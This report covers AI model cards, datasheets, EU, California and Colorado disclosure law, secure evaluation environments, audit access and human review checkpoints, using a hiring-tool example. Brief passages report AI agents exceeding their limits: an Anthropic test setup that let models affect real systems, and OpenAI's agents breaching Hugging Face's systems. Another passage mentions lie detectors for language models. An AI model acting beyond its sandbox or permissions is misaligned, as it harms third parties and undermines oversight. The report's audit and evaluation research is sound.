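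The second example is a card for a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is, and it shows why each version needs its own results. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth handled them much more evenly. A company that relied on an old card could reject a tool whose makers had since fixed the problem, or trust one that had got worse.

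A system card covers the product people use, which may combine one or more models with standing instructions, content filters and access to other software. Any of these can change the results, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added company details to a hiring prompt. AI companies also use the name for the long reports they publish with new models, which include bias scores and the results of capability and security tests.

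The accuracy of all these documents depends on their authors' honesty. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in model cards and thought it unlikely that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. They regarded outside audits as a necessary complement.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before putting a system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV, which lists the required contents, uses the word "datasheets". The provider must describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also include signed and dated test reports and the metrics it used to check for discriminatory effects. If a hiring tool had learned from managers' past choices, an honest description of the labelling would show that. But the provider gives authorities the documentation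 on request and doesn't have to publish it. For hiring tools, the duty begins only in December 2027.

The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summary follows a European Commission template and describes the main sources of the training content. It may help a newspaper find out whether a model was trained on its articles, but it is too broad to show how a particular dataset was labelled.

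California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the data's sources, the types of label, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work. A tool that only scores applicants isn't generative, so the law doesn't require its vendor to publish a summary.

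Colorado's SB 26-189 will cover such a tool from 1 January 2027 if the tool materially influences hiring decisions. Besides providing the statements of uses, data and limitations described earlier, developers must notify deployers of updates likely to affect a tool's outputs, and keep version identifiers and change logs. A developer may protect trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if it withholds information that the deployer needs for its notices to applicants.

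The Colorado law requires only "categories" of training data, and its list of required documents does not include test results by group. The vendor in the hiring example could probably meet the data requirement by writing "CVs and past interview decisions". It would have to warn employers about biased labels only if the bias was a known limitation. This gives vendors an incentive not to examine their labels, because a vendor that had never done so would have less to disclose than one that had.

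### What developers leave blank

Most evidence on completeness comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, although these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to find which sections the authors had filled in:

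| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even where developers reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

Fewer datasets had usable documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023, of which 7,433 (30.9%) had a non-empty card and another 6,578 had an empty one. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in those top 100 cards.

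These counts are now out of date, and the site has grown to almost three million models. Newer studies show that cards have become nearly universal among popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 had some safety-specific content. Only 183 cards contained a keyword about harmful bias or homogenisation, and that count is generous because a single vague warning could contain the keyword.

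Within this group, the number of safety and governance keywords had almost no relationship with downloads and depended much more on the developer. Models from Meta and Google tended to have more keywords, and Alibaba's Qwen models fewer. An employer therefore cannot assume that a widely used model has a thorough card.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, data, licences and known limits. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The fields that identify the model were always complete, but those for limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or missing. The extraction software may have caused some of these gaps, but the general result agrees with the earlier, smaller counts.

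Model documentation often omits the information a bias tester needs most. *When Models Meet Users* cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias.

Hugging Face hosts many small projects, so poor documentation there might say little about the largest companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers those companies directly. For its third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclosed about their main model:

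| Area | Average score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building the model, such as data, labour and computing | 9.2 of 34 | 27% |
| The model, its tests and its release | 13.8 of 30 | 46% |
| Use, policies and effects after release | 17.8 of 36 | 49% |

Total scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and averaged 41. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero in the first area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three points each.

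Most companies published test results, but usually without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This omission is serious because a model trained on the test questions can score well through memorization.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made others stricter, so the fall is not good evidence that companies became more secretive. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing and energy use it had disclosed in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

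### Whether documents change decisions

Critics suspect that developers fill in documentation without thinking, just to comply. The completeness studies give this some support. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 85% appeared to come from tools that write part of the card automatically. Developers fill in what software can supply, or what helps others run the model, and more often skip the sections that require them to judge their own work.

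When Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were likewise selective about which ethical issues they documented.

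A completed section can also be useless. Chae and colleagues object to warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that do not specify how the model was tested or when it failed. Such a warning may protect the developer, but an employer cannot use it to choose between two models.

There is less evidence on the other side. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the team, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They measured how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then estimated the effect by subtracting the change for 92 similar models that they left alone.

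Downloads rose by 29% (uncertainty range 11% to 48%) for the 16 models in the second batch, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect there. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect, but the result from this larger batch is still evidence against a general claim that cards increase use.

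More downloads would in any case show only that a card attracted users. A card that works as intended should sometimes lead people to reject a model, and the experiment could not distinguish careful choices from responses to good presentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, which weakens the common excuse that documenting an existing model takes too long. Documenting years of hiring decisions would take longer, especially if nobody had kept notes.

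Outside pressure has had a clearer effect on disclosure. When the index's researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some companies set up internal processes to produce it. These changes in company behaviour do not yet amount to changes in the models or in how people use them.

Users can also ignore a card's restrictions. Of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' study, only 106 had cards that referred to an acceptable-use policy, and 61% had permissive open-source licences. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences, which grant broad rights to use and modify a model, often override a separate list of forbidden uses. A developer who writes "not for hiring decisions" on a card may therefore have no legal means of stopping an employer from using the model that way.

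Documentation is more likely to affect a decision if work can't proceed without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that organisations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their internal register. Software can enforce such rules by blocking a new model if the record of its data is missing or a test result falls below the threshold. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of this and similar mechanisms. Many described designs or prototypes, and few tested them in realistic working conditions.

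An automatic check can confirm that the label field contains text, but a person has to understand what it means. In the hiring example, the company could require its head of recruitment to read the datasheet and approve the labels before training begins. If the entry reads "manager's decision, not checked", training would have to wait for the blind assessment.

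## Secure environments for evaluation

Calculating an impact ratio requires records of applicants' sex or race and of the tool's recommendations. Different organisations often hold these records, and each has reasons not to share them. Employers fear exposing applicants' personal data and breaking data protection law. Vendors fear that an evaluator with unrestricted access to a tool could copy it or reveal how it works. Evaluators also keep their test questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass.

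A secure evaluation environment is a restricted setting for testing a system on sensitive data without leaking the data or affecting the outside world. How restricted it should be depends on what the evaluator needs to see.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into levels. Applied to a hiring tool, the main ones are:

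| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Whether changing a name changes the recommendation |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability behind an answer | Small effects that a yes-or-no answer hides |
| White-box | Sees everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can retrain it | Whether the model represents an applicant's race internally, as Karvonen and Marks found |
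| Outside-the-box | Gets the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether the training labels came from biased decisions |

An intermediate arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, lets the evaluator run any analysis on the model's internals through an interface but not copy the weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues that testers who can only query a model may miss rare failures, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. It adds that they cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It argues that such access should be the minimum for an audit, because it provides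 concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of the system's internals.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give some support to both positions in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small models on invented data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained other neural networks as auditors to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The smaller benefit makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and auditors can already see outputs through queries.

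The results were very different in another experiment, where the auditor had to detect when a developer cheated by passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. On average, seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08, and also seeing the model's internal layers added about 0.11 more.

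These models had only five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a real hiring tool, but the general lesson is still useful. An auditor who trusts the vendor's answers should ask for more applicant records before asking for the model's weights. Without that trust, the auditor needs to see inside the model or send queries that the vendor cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

Access to a model's internals also has limits. Detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained to spot one type of lie in large language models averaged 0.99 on that type but 0.67 on others.

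### Rooms where only checked results leave

Statistical offices have long run secure research facilities for census and tax records, and the same design suits hiring data. An auditor applies to the organisation that holds the records, naming the people who will work on them and the results they want. If the organisation approves, it replaces job applicants' names with codes and loads the records onto machines without an internet connection. The auditor brings in a program, runs it and asks to take out a table of results. A staff member reads the table and releases it only if the figures could not expose anyone.

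That last check can interfere with a bias test. Facilities often withhold small counts because a figure about three people may reveal something about each of them. In New York City's worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and a rule against releasing counts below 10 would hide the 7. The facility could release only the impact ratio of 0.79, but readers then couldn't judge whether chance explained it. If the tool has not changed, it is usually better to combine several years of data, as the 1978 guidelines suggested for small groups.

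Developers can also host auditors on site and give them full access to a model there. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Auditors who cannot visit may be able to work with a mock version of the model and data that the developer provides, with the same format but no real content. They write and debug their test on the mock version, then send the finished program to the developer, which runs it on the real model and data and returns the results. The auditors never handle real records, but they depend on the developer to run the program unchanged.

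Deciding what information may leave a secure environment is harder for a model than for a table of data. Casper and colleagues note that a small part of a model's weights may be safe to share, while some calculations based on the weights could let someone rebuild the model. They recommend a process in which a developer can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

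Other designs let organisations combine their records without showing them to each other. One method splits each number into random parts and gives the parts to servers run by different organisations. Suppose an employer wants to contribute the number of women its tool recommended, which is 37. Its computer sends one server a random number below 1,000, say 812, and sends the other 225. These add up to 1,037, and dropping the thousand leaves 37. Either part alone reveals nothing, because it could belong to any number from 0 to 999.

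A second employer splits its figure, 54, into 390 and 664. Each server adds the parts it holds and drops any thousands, which gives 202 and 889. These add up to 1,091, and dropping the thousand leaves 91, the sum of 37 and 54. Each server receives only random-looking parts, and the total can be revealed only if both operators agree to release their sums. The protection fails if the operators secretly pool the parts.

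Protected hardware instead uses a processor that can set aside an area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The vendor and the employer first agree on a program that calculates only selection rates. The chip then produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. After both sides have checked the statement, the vendor sends in its encrypted model and the employer sends in its encrypted applications. The program outputs the selection rates, and the chip erases everything else.

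This is much faster than calculating on encrypted data, so it can handle a large model. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

### An impact ratio without individual records

Encryption can also let an auditor calculate an impact ratio without seeing anyone's record. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and all state their sex on a confidential form. A survey company holds the forms and the vendor knows whom its tool recommended, but neither will show its records to the other or to the auditor.

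The method needs a type of encryption that allows addition. If E(x) is the encrypted version of a number x, anyone can combine E(a) and E(b) to get E(a + b), without learning a, b or the sum. The three organisations agree in advance that the auditor will receive only two encrypted totals, and then proceed as follows:

1. The auditor creates two keys, one that encrypts and one that decrypts. It gives the encryption key to the others and keeps the decryption key.
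2. The survey company writes 1 for each woman and 0 for each man. It encrypts every number separately and sends the results to the vendor, labelled with applicant codes. Encryption adds randomness, so two encrypted 1s look different and the vendor cannot sort women from men.
3. The vendor combines the encrypted numbers for all 1,000 applicants into one total, and those for the 450 applicants its tool recommended into another. It cannot read either total.
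4. The vendor sends the auditor both encrypted totals, with the figures 1,000 and 450.
5. The auditor decrypts the totals and gets 400 and 150. So 400 applicants were women, and the tool recommended 150 of them.

Subtraction shows that the tool recommended 300 of the 600 men. The selection rates are 37.5% for women and 50% for men, and the impact ratio is 0.75. The z-test gives −3.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, and the auditor found this without learning any applicant's sex or result.

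Even with encryption, the vendor could leave out some applicants or misreport whom it recommended, so the auditor should compare its figures with the employer's own list of interviews. The vendor could also send one applicant's encrypted answer instead of a total, and the auditor would learn that person's sex. Repeated requests can leak information even when the totals are accurate. If a second request covered the same applicants except one, subtracting the totals would reveal the missing person's sex. Someone therefore has to check each request against the earlier ones before approving it.

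Adding up encrypted numbers for 1,000 applicants takes little computation, but running a large language model on encrypted CVs is so much slower than running it on unencrypted ones that protected hardware or a secure facility is more realistic.

### Secret questions and isolated machines

Newer models may have been trained on public test questions, such as those in the BBQ bias benchmark. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing a few sample questions and keeping the rest secret. But testing a commercial model means sending the secret questions to the company that runs it, which may keep a copy.

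It is safer for the developer to put the model on a machine that the evaluator controls. The evaluator runs the questions there, shares only overall scores, and decides when to release them. If the developer will not hand over the model, they can use protected hardware or a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions. Evaluators should also write new questions regularly. If a model does much better on old questions than on equally hard new ones, the old questions have probably leaked.

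AI agents need isolation because they can act during a test. If an agent that screens applicants can send email, a test with invented candidates could end in messages to real people. Testers therefore run the agent on a machine cut off from outside networks, with imitation versions of the mail system and the applicant database. They give it invented cases and collect logs and scores, and a named person has to approve any outside connection. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that a test setup wrongly connected to the internet had let its models affect real systems. Testers should check the isolation before each run.

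### The pymetrics agreement

Most outside evaluators rely on a contract and much simpler technology. The study that found adverse impact hidden in pooled hiring data depended on a contract between pymetrics and a university. Bommasani and colleagues printed the contract in an appendix. The company transferred the records to the researchers, with codes in place of candidates' names. The university had to keep the records on encrypted devices, list everyone with access and log each use. It could not pass the data to anyone else or try to identify applicants.

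Pymetrics had no veto over the findings. It had 30 days to review a paper before publication, and during that time it could require the researchers to remove only its confidential information. It could also ask for up to 30 more days to file a patent application. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem at once and have the paper describe its efforts. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but the researchers could still publish results they already had.

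Confidentiality limited what the public learned. The data identified the employers, but the paper describes them by industry, region and revenue, so a rejected applicant cannot use the paper to find out whether a particular employer's model had adverse impact.

Access ended on 31 December 2025, and the university had to delete the data within 24 hours. The paper appeared in June 2026, so anyone checking its figures against the records has to ask the company. The deadline protects applicants, but a better agreement might have let a secure facility keep a copy for other researchers to check. The researchers had the scores but not the models, so they also relied on pymetrics to run their simulation.

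The earlier audit that pymetrics funded gave outsiders more access to the system. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, who led the audit, writes on his web page *Algorithm Audits* that the company supplied source code, documentation and representative datasets. The company did not know in advance which tests the team would run, which made it harder to prepare the system for them. Wilson published a lightly redacted report and the agreements behind it, including his promise not to work for a competitor. That promise was a simple way to protect trade secrets without restricting the tests.

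### Sensitive data under EU law

European companies also face a legal obstacle to bias testing. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and certain other matters unless an exception applies. This ban does not cover sex or age, so an employer can test for bias by sex under the ordinary rules but needs an exception to test by ethnicity.

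The AI Act originally contained such an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Union widened it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Article 4a now also covers the deployers of high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that uses a hiring tool can rely on it as well as the vendor. The data must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and the company must meet all of these conditions:

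- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
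- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

An employer that wants an impact ratio for its real applicants could probably meet the condition on synthetic data, since synthetic data cannot show who actually applied. The ban on access by other parties is a bigger problem, because it appears to stop the employer from sending ethnicity records to its vendor or an outside auditor, and one of them may be the only organisation able to run the test. An auditor could instead send the employer a program and receive only totals, which would fit the rule better. Article 4a does not settle whether encrypted records, like those in the worked example, count as data that another party has received.

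The duty to delete can also make it harder to check later whether a correction worked, because the company may have to collect the data again.

The EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that any wider exception should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text largely reflects that advice. However, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. The wider exception also creates no duty to test, so a deployer that would prefer not to know whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group can choose not to use the data.

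### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. It may involve real customers and consist largely of legal advice, unlike a sandbox in computing, which is usually an isolated machine. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had them, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). AI is now the most common technology among applicants to the FCA's innovation services. It featured in 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026).

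Under the AI Act, every EU country must run at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a deadline the Omnibus moved from August 2026. In August 2025 only Spain had a working AI sandbox and 16 countries had not announced any plans, according to a count cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). In a sandbox, the company and the authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests in real conditions. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority must take part in supervising it.

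Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reported that the country's sandbox gave training and advice to the companies behind twelve high-risk systems. The sandbox's main public product is a set of technical guides to the AI Act, which AESIA published in December 2025. The Spanish government's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) presents the guides as a practical reference for companies until the technical standards are ready. A German pilot with two use cases mainly worked out what companies expect from a sandbox and how to organise one, according to ZEVEDI's *AI regulatory sandbox pilot project* (2026).

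Guidance is useful while the standards are delayed, but it does not show that the twelve systems treat people fairly. The exit report that participants write together at the end of a project could be more useful. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that such reports can serve as an audit trail and show other companies how a regulator interprets the law. For a hiring tool, a useful report would include selection rates by group and what the company changed because of them.

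Some sandboxes also relax the rules during a test, which shifts risk onto the people in it. In September 2026 nine American organisations wrote to Senate leaders about a bill that would authorise AI test projects in finance (Common Cause and others, 2026). They warned that it would let firms get sweeping exemptions from financial services laws, with too few safeguards against discrimination. A company can test a lending model on past applications without affecting anyone, but if it uses the model to decide on real loans, the applicants need the same protection as any other borrower.

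### What secure testing costs, and who controls it

Secure facilities need staff to approve projects and check results, and encrypted calculations need specialists to set them up. An employer testing its own tool on its own applicants needs only a spreadsheet and good access controls. The extra expense is easier to justify when one vendor's tool screens millions of people, or when the records belong to several organisations that do not trust one another.

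The owner of an AI system usually decides who may test it and what they see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes practical obstacles, such as developers updating a model halfway through an evaluation or switching to a weaker version under heavy demand without telling the evaluator, either of which can invalidate the results.

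Goyal and colleagues give a recent example of restricted access. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

Technical security does not prevent this sort of selection and can make it harder to notice. An auditor who receives only encrypted totals cannot see that the vendor left out its worst results. In the pymetrics data, 82 of the 772 positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants. A vendor allowed to choose 20 positions for an audit could avoid all 82. If the auditor drew 20 positions at random from the full list, the chance of missing all 82 would be about 10%, and with 50 positions it would be about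 0.3%. The auditor would still need to check that the list was complete, perhaps against the vendor's invoices.

Casper and colleagues argue that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, so that readers can tell a thorough examination from a few days of queries. This would help readers judge audits, but it would not require companies to allow them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider a similar duty for vendors of hiring tools, partly because their findings may discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily.

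## How human checkpoints are designed and what the law requires of them

A hiring tool that passes its bias tests will still misjudge some applicants. Organisations often respond by promising a "human in the loop", which can mean anything from a recruiter who reads every CV to a manager who could in theory switch the tool off. A human checkpoint is a point where a person must examine an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can change the result. The checkpoint's value depends on what that person sees, how much time they have and what they are allowed to change.

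### Where to put the reviewer

An organisation can place a person at four points, and many systems need more than one of them:

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | Time available | What the reviewer can change | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a decision | One application and the tool's output | Minutes | That decision, before it takes effect | Tool version, output, evidence opened, time spent, decision and reason |
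| Monitoring with power to stop | Totals and alerts, such as selection rates by group | Seconds to days, depending on how fast harm builds up | Whether the system keeps running | Each alert, who responded and when, and the decisions affected |
| Escalation of doubtful cases | One application and the reason for referring it | Minutes to hours | That decision, before it takes effect | As for approval, plus the reason for referral |
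| Appeal afterwards | The whole file, the reasons given and anything the applicant adds | Days or weeks | A decision already in effect | The request, new evidence, reviewer, outcome and reasons |

Approval often leaves some decisions unreviewed, even though it looks like the strongest of these checkpoints. If a tool recommends 50 of 200 applicants and a recruiter checks only those 50, the recruiter can remove weak candidates but will never find a good one among the other 150. Seeing the score first may also lead a recruiter to look for reasons to agree with it, so some designs have the recruiter record a judgement before the software shows the score.

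Monitoring suits systems that make too many decisions for anyone to read. The monitor normally can't correct individual cases, so the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more people it affects. A tool that rejects 400 applicants a day will have rejected 2,000 by the time someone looks at a weekly report. If the employer holds rejection emails for a week, the monitor can still cancel them. The monitor also needs a written threshold for stopping the tool and permission to act on it without a meeting.

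Appeals let people supply evidence the tool never had, such as an explanation for a gap in employment. But they depend on people knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to object. If a tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified people and 10 appeal, a perfect appeal process still leaves 90 errors uncorrected. In hiring, the job may also have gone to someone else by the time an appeal is decided.

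### Routing cases by confidence

Escalation needs a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful. The usual one relies on the model's own confidence:

1. For each case, the model estimates the probability p that the applicant is qualified.
2. The software calculates the confidence c, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. An applicant with p = 0.55 has a confidence of 0.55, and one with p = 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97, because the model is nearly sure that the answer is no.
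3. If c is below a threshold t, the case goes to a person. Otherwise the model's answer takes effect.
4. The organisation sets t according to the errors it will tolerate or the staff it has. With staff for 2,000 reviews, it sorts the cases by c and refers the lowest 2,000.

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. The 2,000 least certain contain 300 of the errors, an error rate of 15%, while the other 8,000 contain 200, or 2.5%. Reviewers spend three minutes on each referred case, which takes 100 hours. They fix 60% of the 300 errors (180) and wrongly overturn 3% of the 1,700 sound decisions (51). The errors that remain are:

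200 + (300 − 180) + 51 = 371

The checkpoint has removed 129 errors, about a quarter of the total. Other ways of using reviewers do much worse:

| Arrangement | Hours | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 2,000 least certain, three minutes each | 100 | 180 | 51 | 371 |
| 2,000 least certain, 90 seconds each | 50 | 120 | 85 | 465 |
| 2,000 at random, three minutes each | 100 | 60 | 57 | 497 |
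| All 10,000, three minutes each | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 |

The third row assumes that reviewers with half the time fix 40% of errors instead of 60%, and wrongly overturn 5% of sound decisions instead of 3%. Halving the time then saves 50 hours but loses nearly three-quarters of the benefit. If the rushed reviewers fixed only 30% of errors and overturned 6% of sound decisions, 512 errors would remain, more than with no review. An organisation has to measure these rates for its own reviewers, and the experiments in the next section show how much they can vary.

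The last row may be surprising, because reviewing everything sounds safest. It fails because most decisions were right to begin with, which gives reviewers many more chances to spoil a sound decision than to mend a bad one. If reviewers fix a share f of errors and wrongly overturn a share w of sound decisions, review reduces errors only where the tool's error rate is above:

w / (f + w) = 0.03 / (0.60 + 0.03) ≈ 4.8%

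The referred cases, at 15%, are well above this level, and the confident ones, at 2.5%, are below it. At 90 seconds per case, the break-even rate rises to 0.05 / 0.45, or 11%.

These sums count all errors equally. A needless interview takes an hour of an employer's time, while a wrongful rejection may deprive someone of a job, so an employer could reasonably set a higher threshold for rejections, for example by referring any with a confidence below 0.99 to a reviewer. It should also check whether the model's confidence is lower for some groups than others, because applicants in those groups would wait longer for an answer.

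### Errors the model is sure about

Confidence routing relies on a model being less confident when it is wrong, but a model that has learned a prejudice from its training data may be both confident and wrong. Suppose the 8,000 confident decisions include 600 rejections of people with career breaks, all with a confidence of at least 0.97, and 120 of those people were qualified. If those scores were accurate, there would be no more than about 18 errors. Routing sends none of the 600 to a reviewer, so all 120 errors would stand even if the reviewers never made a mistake.

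Checking the confidence figures against past decisions will not reveal the problem if earlier managers also rejected people with career breaks. When a language model writes "95% confident", that figure is only more generated text, so the employer must test whether such answers are right 95% of the time.

A common safeguard is to also send reviewers a random sample of confident decisions. In this example, a sample of 400 would take 20 hours to review and contain about 10 errors. Reviewers would find six of them and wrongly overturn about 12 sound decisions, so the pattern would be very hard to see.

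A targeted sample works much better. If reviewers check 200 of the rejections of people with career breaks, they can expect to overturn about 29, correcting 24 of the 40 real errors and wrongly reversing five sound decisions. In 200 of the other confident decisions, they would overturn about seven. The difference would be clear after 20 hours of work. But someone first has to suspect that the model mishandles career breaks, usually because of a result in the group tests described earlier, such as a low selection rate for women. As in the blind assessment, reviewers should work from written criteria without seeing the model's answer.

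### When European law counts a decision as human

Routing also has a legal consequence, because the 8,000 confident decisions in the example take effect without anyone looking at them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chance at a job would normally count as such an effect.

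Article 22 has three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In guidance they endorsed in 2018, EU data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. An employer with 200 applications would find it harder to show that automated sifting is necessary.

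Under the same guidance, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a recruiter merely clicks "confirm". A person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture, and that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. Without the ruling, the borrower would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain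 the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a vendor that scores job applicants. If employers almost never interview anyone who scores below 60, the vendor may be making the decision, even though a recruiter signs each rejection. The Court did not say how often a recipient must follow the score, so it is unclear how the ruling applies to a recruiter who departs from it in one case out of five.

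Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

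The Act requires a person to approve each decision only for some uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer could therefore meet Article 14 with a well-designed stop button and trained staff, and still breach Article 22 because nobody considered individual rejections. Employers that use hiring tools must already comply with Article 22, but the Article 14 duties have not started.

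### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

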